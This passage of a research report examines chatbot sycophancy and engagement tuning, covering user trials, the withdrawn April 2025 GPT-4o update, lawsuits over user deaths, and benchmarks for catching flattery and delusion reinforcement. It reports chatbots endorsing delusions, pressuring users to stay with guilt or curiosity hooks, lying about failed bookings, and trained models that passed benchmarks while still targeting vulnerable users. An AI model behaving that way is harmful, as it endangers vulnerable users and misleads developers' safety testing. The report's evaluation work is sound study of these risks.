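- They spent about as much time with other people, and their emotional well-being and intellectual humility didn't measurably change.

The difference in social satisfaction is small. The sycophantic chatbot may have made people less satisfied with their friends, or the neutral one may have made them more satisfied. Participants without AI answered only the first and last surveys, so there is no weekly baseline to show which happened.

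Affirmation seems to keep its appeal longer than friendliness. Participants felt more understood by the sycophantic chatbot as the weeks went by, even though it remembered nothing from earlier conversations, whereas Kirk's participants felt less understood over time. Longer trials might therefore correct developers' overestimate of how much users value friendliness, but not their overestimate of the value of affirmation.

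In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, those who had one conversation about a conflict with a sycophantic chatbot blamed the other person no more than those who had used a neutral one, and were no worse at seeing the other person's side. Part of the effect in the *Science* study may therefore come from its critical replies, although the two studies' questions differed.

### Whether a choice of styles helps

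Companies could let users choose a chatbot's style. To see what users would pick, Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try all three versions, unlabelled and in random order, and choose one to continue with. The sycophantic version was chosen by 54.6% of them, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it were more likely than the others to mention feeling understood, but no more likely to say that their choice gave the most useful advice.

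Offering a choice therefore didn't remove the preference for sycophancy. Everyone in the experiment had a choice, so the result can't show whether choosing weakened the preference a little. People decided after only three exchanges with each version, when first impressions count most, and the versions weren't labeled. Because 45% chose something else, a company that gave everyone the most popular style would override the preference of nearly half its users.

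The choice also conflicts with what people say they want from an AI. In another of the team's studies, 228 people rated the support they would look for when facing a personal problem. They valued care and validation far more from someone close to them than from an AI, but valued practical advice about equally from both. When another group talked to the chatbots, the sycophantic one provided more care and validation than the neutral one but no better information.

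### Keeping people after they say goodbye

Engagement can also rise when people don't like what the chatbot is doing. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. GPT-4o played the user in 200 conversations on each of six apps. In each conversation, it chatted for four exchanges and then said it was leaving. Two of the researchers classified the apps' replies.

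In the five commercial apps that offer friendship, romance or role-play, 37% of the replies used guilt, neediness, curiosity or similar pressure to try to keep the user. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellness and belongs to a public benefit corporation, used no such pressure in its replies.

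The audit can't show whether engagement training caused the difference. Chai had the lowest rate of the five, although its developers had trained earlier models to bring users back. Several of the apps also host user-written characters, and a model playing a possessive lover may write clingy messages without being trained to.

To measure the effect of such replies, the researchers had 1,161 people chat with a GPT-4 chatbot for 15 minutes, say goodbye and then receive one of six replies. Participants were free to leave at once. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and said how likely they would be to stop using the app. The table combines the results of both experiments. The wording of the neutral reply differed slightly between them.

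| Chatbot's reply to the goodbye | Extra seconds | Extra messages | Intention to quit (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Says it has one more thing to tell the user | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Complains that it didn't get an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Asks whether the user is leaving already | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Begs the user not to abandon it | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

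The hint at something more made people curious, and the other replies often made them angry enough to answer back. They didn't stay because they were enjoying themselves. In 75% of the 250 continued conversations that the researchers read, the user repeated that they were leaving. Many were just being polite. A metric that counts messages would record all this as engagement, just as Twitter's formula counted an angry reply as much as a friendly one.

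Manipulation that users recognize may be bad for business, since begging and grabbing made them much more likely to say they would quit. But the curiosity hook kept people longest and didn't raise their intention to quit. In a replication with 1,160 people, it worked equally well after 5 and 15 minutes of conversation, again without making the chat more enjoyable. A company that tested for both engagement and complaints could therefore still choose it. It is unclear whether the hook would keep working, because participants encountered it only once and users may soon tire of it if they encounter it every evening.

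### Returning and heavy use

None of these trials measured whether friendliness or sycophancy makes people come back of their own accord. The *Science* study measured stated intentions, and participants in the trials lasting several weeks were paid to return. Chai's live tests measured retention but not sycophancy. A company could find out by measuring both in the same A/B test.

The four-week trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab let people decide how much to use the chatbot. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 981 people to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. None of these assignments significantly affected any of the trial's four outcomes, which included loneliness and problematic use. Each voice or text group had about 330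 people, so the trial could easily have missed an effect smaller than a tenth of a standard deviation. An earlier account of the trial, OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), had linked personal conversations to more loneliness and non-personal ones to more dependence, but the later result gives little reason to rely on those patterns.

People who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever group they were in. Heavy use may have caused this, for example by taking up time they would have spent with friends. But people who were becoming lonelier may also have turned to the chatbot more. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports that sustained AI companionship predicts lower well-being through less human interaction, but such a link doesn't show whether heavy use is the cause unless researchers control how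 much people use the chatbot. They could do this by paying a random half of heavy users to cut down.

### Where chatbots help

Some people benefit from AI companions, at least for a while. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reviews experiments in which talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness more than watching YouTube, writing in a journal or using an ordinary AI assistant. It helped about as much as talking to a human stranger, and the relief came from feeling heard. In one study, however, texting daily with a randomly chosen peer reduced loneliness more than texting with a chatbot. The peers had met briefly in person beforehand, which may have given them an advantage.

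Chatbots built to improve people's health have had better results than the friendly general-purpose model in Kirk's trial. The same review describes a six-week study in which a wellness companion improved students' emotional and general well-being compared with students who didn't get the app. ReachMD, a medical news site, reports on a randomized trial of 995 university students in distress, in which those who used a conversational AI platform had less anxiety after 12 weeks than those in face-to-face group therapy. These trials differed in their participants as well as their chatbots, so they don't isolate the effect of the developers' aims. But they show that a chatbot can offer emotional support without making people worse off on average.

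Emotional support would be hard to confine to specialized products. Most of the people Vecchione and colleagues interviewed had started using chatbots for work, study or planning and gradually began discussing personal problems, often without noticing the change. Some preferred a chatbot because they didn't want to wear out their friends with complaints. So a company that tunes a work assistant for appeal is also tuning a product that some users will rely on when they are lonely.

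### Small averages and vulnerable users

Sycophancy also affects people who aren't already vulnerable. Ibrahim and colleagues found that its main effects were no stronger among people with weaker social ties, more agreeable personalities or more trust in AI. The *Science* study also found effects across a broad range of people. A shift of a fifth of a standard deviation hardly matters to one person but could matter across hundreds of millions of users.

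Average results are little guide to severe harm. OpenAI analysed nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions and found that emotional use was rare and concentrated in a small group, even among heavy users of the voice mode. People in this group were more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend.

Trials of this size would probably miss severe harm to a small group of users. About 800 people in Kirk's trial had a relationship-seeking chatbot. If such a chatbot seriously harmed one user in a thousand, there would be a 45% chance that none of the 800 was affected. At the same rate, a product with 200 million users would seriously harm 200,000 people. The trial also limited conversations to a few minutes a day and monitored participants' welfare, as it had to, which makes severe harm less likely than in ordinary use. Lawsuits over the deaths of chatbot users concern rare harms like these, and finding no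 effect on the average participant is no evidence that such harms don't occur.

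## What happened in deployed chatbots

Lawsuits, journalists and chatbot companies have made public some of the severe harms that trials with people would probably miss. These records can show that a chatbot endorsed a delusion or a dangerous plan, and sometimes how its developer overlooked the problem. They rarely show whether tuning for engagement was the cause. They also rarely show how often this happens, because companies hold most of the conversations.

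### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, over April 24 and 25, 2025. Users quickly complained that it flattered them. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, describes a user who asked as a joke whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea. ChatGPT replied that it had potential. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts a more serious case, reported by Bloomberg, in which someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations that celebrated going hungry, and ChatGPT wrote them.

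OpenAI monitored the reactions over the weekend. Late on Sunday it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring an older version, which took about a day.

OpenAI then published two explanations. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback while trying to improve the model's default personality. In the second, published on May 2, it explained that the update combined several changes, including a new reward based on thumbs up and thumbs down, better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

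We would expect this from the covariance condition if users preferred some flattering replies to honest ones. But neither account reports what happened when OpenAI removed the thumbs reward and kept the other changes, so outsiders can't tell how much of the sycophancy came from user feedback.

OpenAI's automatic tests had generally looked good, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the update, but some of the company's expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the test results and released the update because users had responded well, a decision it later called wrong. The A/B test had correctly measured whether people liked the new version.

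### Choosing the version that brought users back

Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, describe a second way in which user approval shaped the update. Engineers made many candidate versions of GPT-4o, then ran A/B tests on the handful that scored best on tests of intelligence and safety. According to four employees, users preferred the replies of a version known internally as HH and were more likely to return to it daily. HH became the April update.

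OpenAI's accounts mention only "usage patterns" among the measures in its A/B tests. If the employees are right, the company used an engagement objective twice, once when it trained on thumbs ratings and again when it chose between finished versions. Removing the thumbs reward would then have left the engagement objective in place for choosing between versions.

The accounts also differ on what the testers noticed. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told the Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. A member of that team said HH felt off, and the article describes the model as too eager to validate users and keep conversations going. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the formal test reports.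 Either way, people who talked to the model at length noticed something that the metrics did not show.

OpenAI tracks return visits but disputes what this implies about its aims. Its spokesperson Hannah Wong told the Times that the company wants "healthy engagement". Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, said that when he began measuring usage in early 2023, some colleagues questioned why it mattered at all.

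The rollback also fixed less than it appeared to. OpenAI described the restored version, which dated from late March, as more balanced. But its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and the restored version was one of them. Hundreds of millions of people therefore went on using a model that he considered too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI didn't want to go back further because it would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding.

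OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, but this may not be enough, because participants in a three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues still found affirmation appealing throughout. The company addressed the problem more directly by adding sycophancy tests to its release process and committing to block a release over a model's behaviour, even when the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B results look good.

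### Mental health crises among ChatGPT users

The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. The chatbot told a New York accountant that he was living in a simulated reality. It told a corporate recruiter in Toronto that he had invented a formula that would break the internet, and advised him to warn national security agencies.

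These cases show that the chatbot sometimes endorsed delusions over long conversations. The number of cases is a poor measure of how common this was, because reporters can find only people who come forward or whose families do. OpenAI could have searched its own records, but at the time its investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, not signs of distress.

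OpenAI later estimated that about 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, according to Axios' *The risks of giving ChatGPT more personality* (2025). With 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000 and 1.2 million people. The estimate doesn't measure how many cases of psychosis or mania ChatGPT caused or made worse, because some people would have these conditions without using a chatbot. OpenAI also took its sample after replacing GPT-4o with a less flattering model, so the figures don't cover the period when most of the reported crises began.

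The best-known lawsuit concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August. In court records quoted by PolitiFact, ChatGPT told Adam that his brother had met only the version of him that Adam let him see, while it had seen everything and was still his friend. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, ChatGPT periodically suggested a crisis line, but also discouraged him from telling his family about his intentions and eventually gave him practical information about a method.

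The chat records are evidence of what ChatGPT wrote, but not of why it wrote it. *Friend or Tool?* (2025), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, quotes the family's complaint, which alleges that ChatGPT was "functioning exactly as designed" when it encouraged and validated whatever Adam said. Adam died on April 11, before OpenAI released HH, the update it later withdrew, so HH can't have been responsible. Earlier versions may have had the same fault to a lesser degree.

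After the family sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. This suggests another explanation, that a chatbot gradually stops refusing requests it would have refused at the start. Both explanations could be true, since people will have more long conversations with a chatbot they enjoy talking to. To separate them, researchers would need to test versions trained with and without user feedback on the same long conversations.

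By November 2025, OpenAI faced five wrongful-death suits, and it had received warnings years earlier. In 2020, when the companion app Replika was using OpenAI's technology, OpenAI policy researcher Gretchen Krueger tested how the technology handled questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. Krueger told the Times that training chatbots to keep people coming back was risky, and that some of the harm was "not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

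### Companion apps and Meta's chatbots

Companion apps pursue engagement more openly than general assistants do. Users of Character.ai and Chai spend almost five times as long in those apps each day as ChatGPT users spend in ChatGPT, according to Sensor Tower data in The Washington Post's *Your chatbot friend might be messing with your mind* (2025). Much of this difference would exist even without any tuning, because people open ChatGPT for a quick answer and companion apps to pass the time.

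In a Florida lawsuit over a teenage boy's suicide, screenshots show characters on Character.AI encouraging suicidal thoughts and escalating everyday complaints. The suit also named Google, which had licensed the company's technology and hired its founders. Character.AI barred minors from open-ended chats with its characters in late 2025, and in January 2026 it and Google agreed to settle this case and several similar ones. The agreement did not establish whether the characters caused the boy's death or whether the company had tuned them for engagement. Users had also customized the characters, which makes it harder to separate the effect of the company's training from that of users' instructions.

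*Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports that Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about Replika's risks to minors in early 2023, fined its maker, Luka, €5 million in 2025 and has kept the app banned. The authority enforces data protection law, so its decision doesn't settle whether Replika's manner made users dependent or worsened its advice.

Replika appears to have given some users very harmful replies. Scientific American describes a researcher's analysis of users' posts about the app. Many said it helped them feel less alone, but when one user asked whether they should hurt themselves with a razor, it said they should. It told another that killing themselves would be a good thing. Replika launched in 2017, before sophisticated language models were available. A weak model may answer yes simply because agreement is the most likely continuation, so these replies don't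 prove that anyone trained the chatbot to please users. The company wrote in 2023 that it had fine-tuned its models to respond more safely.

The most direct evidence about Meta's objectives is Nie and colleagues' work on tuning its social chatbots for engagement. In a 2025 interview, Mark Zuckerberg said Meta's AI would become "really compelling" through a "personalization loop" that draws on people's earlier chats and activity on Facebook and Instagram. He suggested it could help with a shortage of friends. A Meta spokesperson told The Washington Post that personalization helps people accomplish what they come to its apps to do.

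These documents show that Meta wanted engagement and built systems to increase it, but not that its chatbots endorsed more harmful plans as a result. Google's reports of longer conversations have the same limitation. In May 2025, Google announced that conversations with Gemini Live, which uses voice and images, were five times longer than text chats. Its spokesperson said that Google was trying to make Gemini more engaging by making it more useful, not by changing its personality. Speaking is quicker than typing, so longer conversations alone can't confirm or refute that claim.

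### The backlash against a colder model

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. It was less validating than GPT-4o and challenged delusional thinking. In October, Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, and Stanford psychiatrists compared the two models and found GPT-5 better at recognizing mental health problems and giving specific advice. However, it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

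Many users disliked the new tone, which the NYU center describes as "muted." The center reports that OpenAI partly restored the old model within 24 hours. OpenAI kept GPT-4o as an option until February 2026, when it permanently retired the model. Thousands of people had protested under the hashtag #Keep4o, according to The Decoder, which reports on Syracuse University researcher Huiqian Lai's analysis of 1,482 of their posts. Users described the loss much as people describe the death of a friend. In *Abrupt Termination*, a clinician quotes one user who wrote that losing GPT-4o hurt as much as grieving for people had.

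Julian De Freitas, whose earlier study examined how companion apps respond to goodbyes, also measured how users react when a chatbot changes. Boles reports that his team analysed 54,861 posts from Reddit communities about Replika and ChatGPT, covering the 30 days before and after a major change to each: Replika's removal of erotic role-play in February 2023 and ChatGPT's switch to GPT-5.

| | Replika | ChatGPT |
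|---|---|---|
| Negative posts before the change | 13% | 20% |
| Negative posts after the change | 38% | 33% |
| Posts about attachment-related loss that also mentioned mental health | about 20% | about 15% |

The last row covers terms such as "depressed" and "can't cope", which are not diagnoses. The percentages are also shares of posts, not people, and upset users probably post more than contented ones. Not every complaint about GPT-5 was about its personality. Platformer reports that OpenAI also raised usage limits for paying users that week, which suggests that some of them were angry about access.

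Even so, the study identifies a risk of tuning for appeal that a test of harmful replies would miss. Once users are attached to a chatbot, making it safer can hurt them. De Freitas doesn't consider attachment a problem in itself, since it can give people a sense of security, but it leaves them exposed to the company's later decisions. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026) found in *“Death” of a Chatbot* that no platform had deliberately designed a way to end these relationships. They expect more of them to end as regulators require protections for vulnerable users.

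The backlash also gave OpenAI a commercial reason to make ChatGPT friendlier again. In October 2025, Turley declared a "Code Orange", telling employees that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. Four employees described the message to the Times, which linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. That month, Altman said the company had mitigated the serious mental health problems and would let ChatGPT act more like a friend. Users could soon choose a "friendly", "candid" or "quirky" personality.

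OpenAI defends this choice by saying that friendliness needn't bring back the flattery. A spokesperson told Axios that warmth and sycophancy come from different behaviours in the model, which the company can train and test independently. The research on warmth suggests that developers can separate the two but that the separation doesn't happen by itself, so OpenAI would have to test each release for it.

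### What companies say they optimize for

OpenAI's stated policy has become more detailed since the update. In August 2025, OpenAI added reminders to take a break during long sessions and said ChatGPT should help people think through questions such as whether to leave a partner, without deciding for them. It had also worked with more than 90 physicians on ways to grade long conversations. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the company commits to optimizing for users' benefit rather than for revenue or time on the site that doesn't benefit them.

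The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganized it around five values, which it introduced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists them as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

The new text includes a warning against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval". Under this text, the model should consider how a user might respond after learning relevant facts or thinking for longer. For example, someone might regret sending an angry email, so the model can raise that possibility. But it should leave the decision to the user, because acting on its own prediction of what people really want would be paternalistic.

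This puts the distinction between revealed and reflective preferences into the model's instructions. But the Model Spec governs how a model should behave in a conversation, not how the company chooses between two models that both seem to comply. OpenAI's policy against maximizing time spent has a similar gap, because a version can bring people back every day without lengthening their sessions. A target for daily users is therefore compatible with both policies, and daily return was the measure on which HH did well.

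Mowshowitz thinks the new version is similar in practice to the old one. He regrets that OpenAI removed or played down principles such as kindness and loving humanity, which the company treated as guidance on style. The change could also help, since a chatbot with fewer instructions about its manner may be less inclined to please. Reading the document is not enough to check either view, because its effect depends on how OpenAI trains its models to follow it.

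### An outside review of ChatGPT for Teens

OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on August 18, 2026, promising stronger protections and less friend-like behaviour. Under OpenAI's rules for users under 18, the model should not encourage emotional dependence or suggest that it has personal feelings for them. The product uses the same underlying chatbot with additional settings, prompts and classifiers.

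Common Sense Media's research arm had tested ChatGPT with teen accounts in July and early August, so it could repeat the same prompts after the launch. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, which covers more than 4,000 prompts, rated the product "Unacceptable Risk". ChatGPT refused explicit sexual role-play, as promised. But it failed to refer teenagers in crisis to help in more than one in four cases where it should have, and it fell below the institute's 95% threshold on three of five severe harms. Some protections had worsened since the launch.

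ChatGPT also still talked like a friend when teenagers treated it like a person. This may be partly because it relies on written instructions, and Kirk and colleagues found that users can get a chatbot to depart from those. Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Rates ChatGPT for Teens an Unacceptable Risk* (2026) adds that the teen version had largely dropped the follow-up questions that chatbots use to keep people talking. It still invited users to stay in the conversation in other ways, even when the simulated teenager was in crisis.

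OpenAI rejects the findings. It told the Associated Press that most of the testing may have happened before the parental controls were fully active (ABC News, *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised*, 2026). This objection matters most for parental alerts. The institute received none from more than a dozen newly linked accounts on which testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating, but did receive alerts from accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. The objection matters less for ChatGPT's responses, and the institute says it confirmed that its accounts were in the new mode before testing them.

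Repeating the prompts makes this stronger evidence than a collection of bad conversations, because the testers didn't select the second set of replies for being harmful. But OpenAI could have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so the teen settings may not explain why some results got worse. The failure rates also apply only to the institute's prompts, not to teenagers' ordinary conversations. Common Sense Media receives money from OpenAI and other technology companies, including some of OpenAI's competitors, so its funding doesn't clearly favour either a harsh or a lenient verdict.

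## Tests on model outputs before release

After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process. Such tests work only if their prompts bring out the behaviour that training changed, and prompts in widely used benchmarks may not.

### Why common benchmarks missed trained manipulation

Williams and colleagues ran three public benchmarks on the chatbots they had trained on simulated users' ratings. The first has 1,070 quiz questions and measures how much a model's accuracy changes when the user suggests an answer. In the second, the model comments on 210 arguments, poems and maths solutions, and the user sometimes claims to like the piece or to have written it. The third has 400 unfinished sentences, and software rates the model's completions for toxicity.

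Scores often hardly changed, even for chatbots whose simulated users had all rewarded harm. The therapy chatbot that had learned to target 2% of users scored the same as the original model. When the team added safety examples during training, scores improved, sometimes beyond the original model's. But the therapy chatbot still encouraged harmful plans, so a developer who relied on these scores would have wrongly concluded that the safety training had worked.

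The chatbots also behaved harmfully in situations they hadn't been trained on. The one trained to give advice on actions, for example, lied about failed bookings. But a quiz question doesn't involve a person tempted to do something harmful, so the model has no one to encourage. Asking a model about its principles doesn't reveal the behaviour either. A therapy chatbot that recommended drugs to vulnerable users also answered that recommending substance use is never excusable.

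Two nearly identical prompts did expose the behaviour. In both, a restaurant owner who has been off methamphetamine for three days asks whether to take a little to get through his shifts. The chatbot told him to take the drug when his profile described him as overly dependent on the chatbot, but challenged the idea when the profile described him as open to other ways of managing stress.

### Comparing two versions on the same prompts

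A developer can build a whole test from such pairs. It gives the same prompts to two checkpoints, or saved versions of the model: the one now in use and the one it may release. It then adds one cue at a time, such as sadness, a false belief, a sign of dependence or a long earlier conversation. The effect of the new training on the model's response to a cue is

(new with cue − new without cue) − (old with cue − old without cue)

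Suppose the old and new versions of a chatbot both endorse a harmful plan 2% of the time when the user shows no sign of dependence. When the user does show one, the old version endorses the plan 3% of the time and the new version 20%. The new training has then added 17 percentage points to the effect of that sign, although the two versions look identical without it. Sadness had a similar effect in the Oxford study, where it widened the gap in error rates between warm and original models from about 7 percentage points to 12.

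The developer should report the difference between versions separately for each group of users, since an average can hide harm to a minority.

Earlier messages can affect a model's reply as much as the current one. In *Beyond Small Talk*, Kwok, Ning and colleagues (2026) kept the depth of the user's current disclosure the same and varied how personal the earlier ones were. For example, a user might mention some design sketches after small talk, or after admitting that they feel like a fraud. Models differed most in whether they accepted or challenged the user's view of the situation. The effect depended on how much the user had confided overall, and it often lasted for several turns after the conversation returned to everyday matters. Tests should therefore include ordinary questions asked after intimate conversations, as well as moments of crisis.

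### How many conversations a test needs

Suppose a chatbot causes harm in 1% of conversations. New training raises this rate to 50% among the 2% of users who are vulnerable and leaves it unchanged for everyone else. The overall rate becomes 0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 50% = 1.98%.

The number of conversations needed to detect the increase depends on how much risk of error the developer accepts. A common choice is a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed (the significance level) and an 80% chance of detecting a real change (the power). Each version then needs about

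n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

conversations, where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates of harm, 1.96 corresponds to the significance level and 0.84 to the power. For 1% and 1.98%, n is about 2,400. With only 800 conversations per version, the developer would miss the change more than 60% of the time.

If the developer tests only conversations with vulnerable users, the rates are 1% and 50%, and the formula gives 9 conversations per version. The formula is unreliable for samples this small, and an exact calculation gives 13. Forty per version would be enough to detect even a rise to 25%. A developer that tests twenty groups of users needs a stricter significance level, because otherwise it should expect about one false alarm even if nothing has changed. Dividing the level by twenty raises the formula's answer only from 9 to about 16.

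Giving both versions the same prompts can also reduce the number of prompts needed from 2,400. If the new version fails on every prompt that the old one failed on, only the additional failures matter, and about 800 prompts are enough. The reduction is smaller in practice because replies vary from run to run. The prompts also need to describe different situations, since testers learn much less from ten near-copies of one gambling story than from ten separate stories.

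Targeted sampling works only if the developer knows which users to imitate. One of the chatbots in the user-feedback study singled out people who liked red, a trait developers would be unlikely to test for. To catch unexpected targeting like this, a developer needs a large sample of realistic conversations that include the information the chatbot normally has about its users. Even a very large sample won't reveal the harm if the prompts leave out the cue that triggers it.

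### ELEPHANT and DarkBench

The ELEPHANT test measures social sycophancy, or excessive protection of the user's self-image. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) developed it in *Social Sycophancy* because earlier tests used questions with a known answer, which requests for advice seldom have. One person in their data had left rubbish bags hanging on a branch in a park that had no bins, and asked whether this was wrong. GPT-4o's reply described their intention to clean up as commendable.

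The current version has four measures. For three of them, GPT-4o judges whether a reply validates the user, softens its criticism or accepts the user's framing of the situation. The fourth, moral sycophancy, is tested by giving the model each side of the same conflict in separate conversations. The model fails if it tells both people that they did nothing wrong. This is the clearest measure because the two verdicts are hard to reconcile and no judge model is needed, whereas validation and gentle wording may just be courtesy.

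In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) ran ELEPHANT on four recent models. They used both the consumer websites and the API, which developers use to send prompts to a model. Most published tests rely on the API. The table shows the percentage of sycophantic results across all four measures.

| Model | API | Consumer website |
|---|---|---|
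| ChatGPT-5.3 | 63.6 | 81.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45.4 | 63.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 47.1 | 57.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 68.3 | 60.5 |

The difference was even larger on some individual measures. DeepSeek sided with both people in 82.3% of conflicts through the API but in 43.0% on its website. ChatGPT did so 24.2 percentage points more often on its website than through the API. Companies may add instructions, safety systems and memory to their consumer products, and the study can't show which of these caused the differences. A developer therefore needs to test a new checkpoint inside the finished product.

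Klem and Peters also submitted each website prompt three times. GPT-4o gave all three replies the same label in only 75.8% of cases on the three measures it judged. Developers who compared one reply from each version would often mistake this variation for an effect of training, so they need to compare rates over many prompts.

*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tests for manipulative design with 660 prompts, written partly with the help of language models. The prompts are meant to bring out six behaviours: favouring the developer's own products, fostering friendship with the user, sycophancy, posing as a person, producing harmful content, and changing the meaning of a text while summarizing or rephrasing it. Three language models judged the replies of 14 models. Fostering friendship appeared in 77% of replies to the prompts for that behaviour, ranging from 41% for Claude 3.5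 Sonnet to 97% for Llama 3 70B. The models tested are now at least two years old, so the published scores are little guide to current ones.

Despite its name, the benchmark's "user retention" category measures whether a reply builds a sense of friendship, and doesn't directly test how the chatbot responds when someone tries to leave. It could therefore miss replies that hint at something more, the tactic that kept people chatting longest in De Freitas's experiment. Sycophancy results also depend on the definition used. DarkBench found sycophancy in only 13% of replies. Gemini 1.5 Flash was the least sycophantic model in ELEPHANT's original results but the most sycophantic in another benchmark, which measured whether models gave in when users disputed their answers.

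### Tests of reinforced delusions

The Decoder's *Spiral-Bench shows which AI models most strongly reinforce users' delusional thinking* describes Spiral-Bench, a test created by AI researcher Sam Paech in which a language model plays an impressionable user in 30 conversations. The benchmark rates behaviours such as flattery, endorsing delusions and giving dangerous advice from 1 to 3 for intensity, then combines the ratings into a safety score from 0 to 100. In the early results that The Decoder reports, GPT-5 and o3 scored above 86 and DeepSeek-R1-0528 scored 22.4.

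In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) adapted Spiral-Bench and had two people grade every turn. GPT-4o's harmful behaviours were nearly twice as intense through the API as in ChatGPT's own interface. Klem and Peters mostly found the opposite for social sycophancy, so developers can't just adjust API scores by a fixed amount. GPT-5's behaviour through the same API also reversed within two months. Each comparison used only 14 conversations per version, but the results show why developers should save the exact checkpoint and settings they tested.

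*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) replaces the simulated user with real transcripts from 18 people who experienced delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots. The tested model reads a transcript up to one of the user's messages and writes the next reply. When it is tested on the following message, it sees the original chatbot's reply instead of its own. All models therefore respond to identical histories, which makes the method well suited to comparing checkpoints.

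GPT-5.4 showed delusional behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion, in 15.6% of tests, while Grok 4.20 without reasoning did so in about 70%. Qwen3.5-9B showed them in about 13% and was the least sycophantic model, but it discouraged self-harm or violence in only 5.0% of the relevant tests, compared with 63.2% for GPT-5.4. A model can therefore avoid flattering a user in crisis without doing much to protect them. Newer and larger models weren't consistently better. For example, Claude Opus 4.7 showed relationship-related behaviours, such as expressing romantic affection, in 27.0% of tests, compared with 13.6% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

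The main test uses at most 20 messages from each conversation. When the researchers added 350 earlier messages, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%, so short tests can miss much of the risk in long conversations.

The researchers deliberately selected harmful conversations, so the rates don't show how often ordinary users encounter these behaviours. GPT-4o, which wrote most of the original replies, showed delusional behaviours in 50.3% of tests, compared with 86.2% in the original transcripts. Part of this drop is expected because the researchers selected the worst replies, and part may come from missing memory and system prompts. Replaying transcripts also can't show where a new model would have led the conversation. Simulated users can show this, but may not behave like real people.

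### Tests of companionship and wellbeing

Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025), in *INTIMA*, used 368 prompts covering 31 behaviours and sorted replies into those that reinforce companionship, those that maintain boundaries and neutral ones. Reinforcing replies were much more common in all four models they tested, including Claude-4 and o3-mini. These results are hard to interpret as a safety score, because comforting a lonely user may be kind and setting a boundary may feel like rejection. But if reinforcing replies became much more common between two checkpoints, a developer could tell that the chatbot had started to present itself more as a companion.

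HumaneBench covers wellbeing more broadly, with 800 scenarios on topics such as body image and unhealthy attachment. Its eight principles, as listed by Built In, include respecting users' attention and fostering healthy relationships. Each model answers under its normal instructions, then under instructions to prioritize wellbeing and instructions to disregard it. ForkLog reports that scores, on a scale from −1 to 1, improved by an average of 16% when models were told to prioritize wellbeing. It also reports that 10 of the 15 models became harmful when told to ignore it. According to Digital Watch's *New benchmark tests chatbot impact on well-being*, only GPT-5, GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept performing well.

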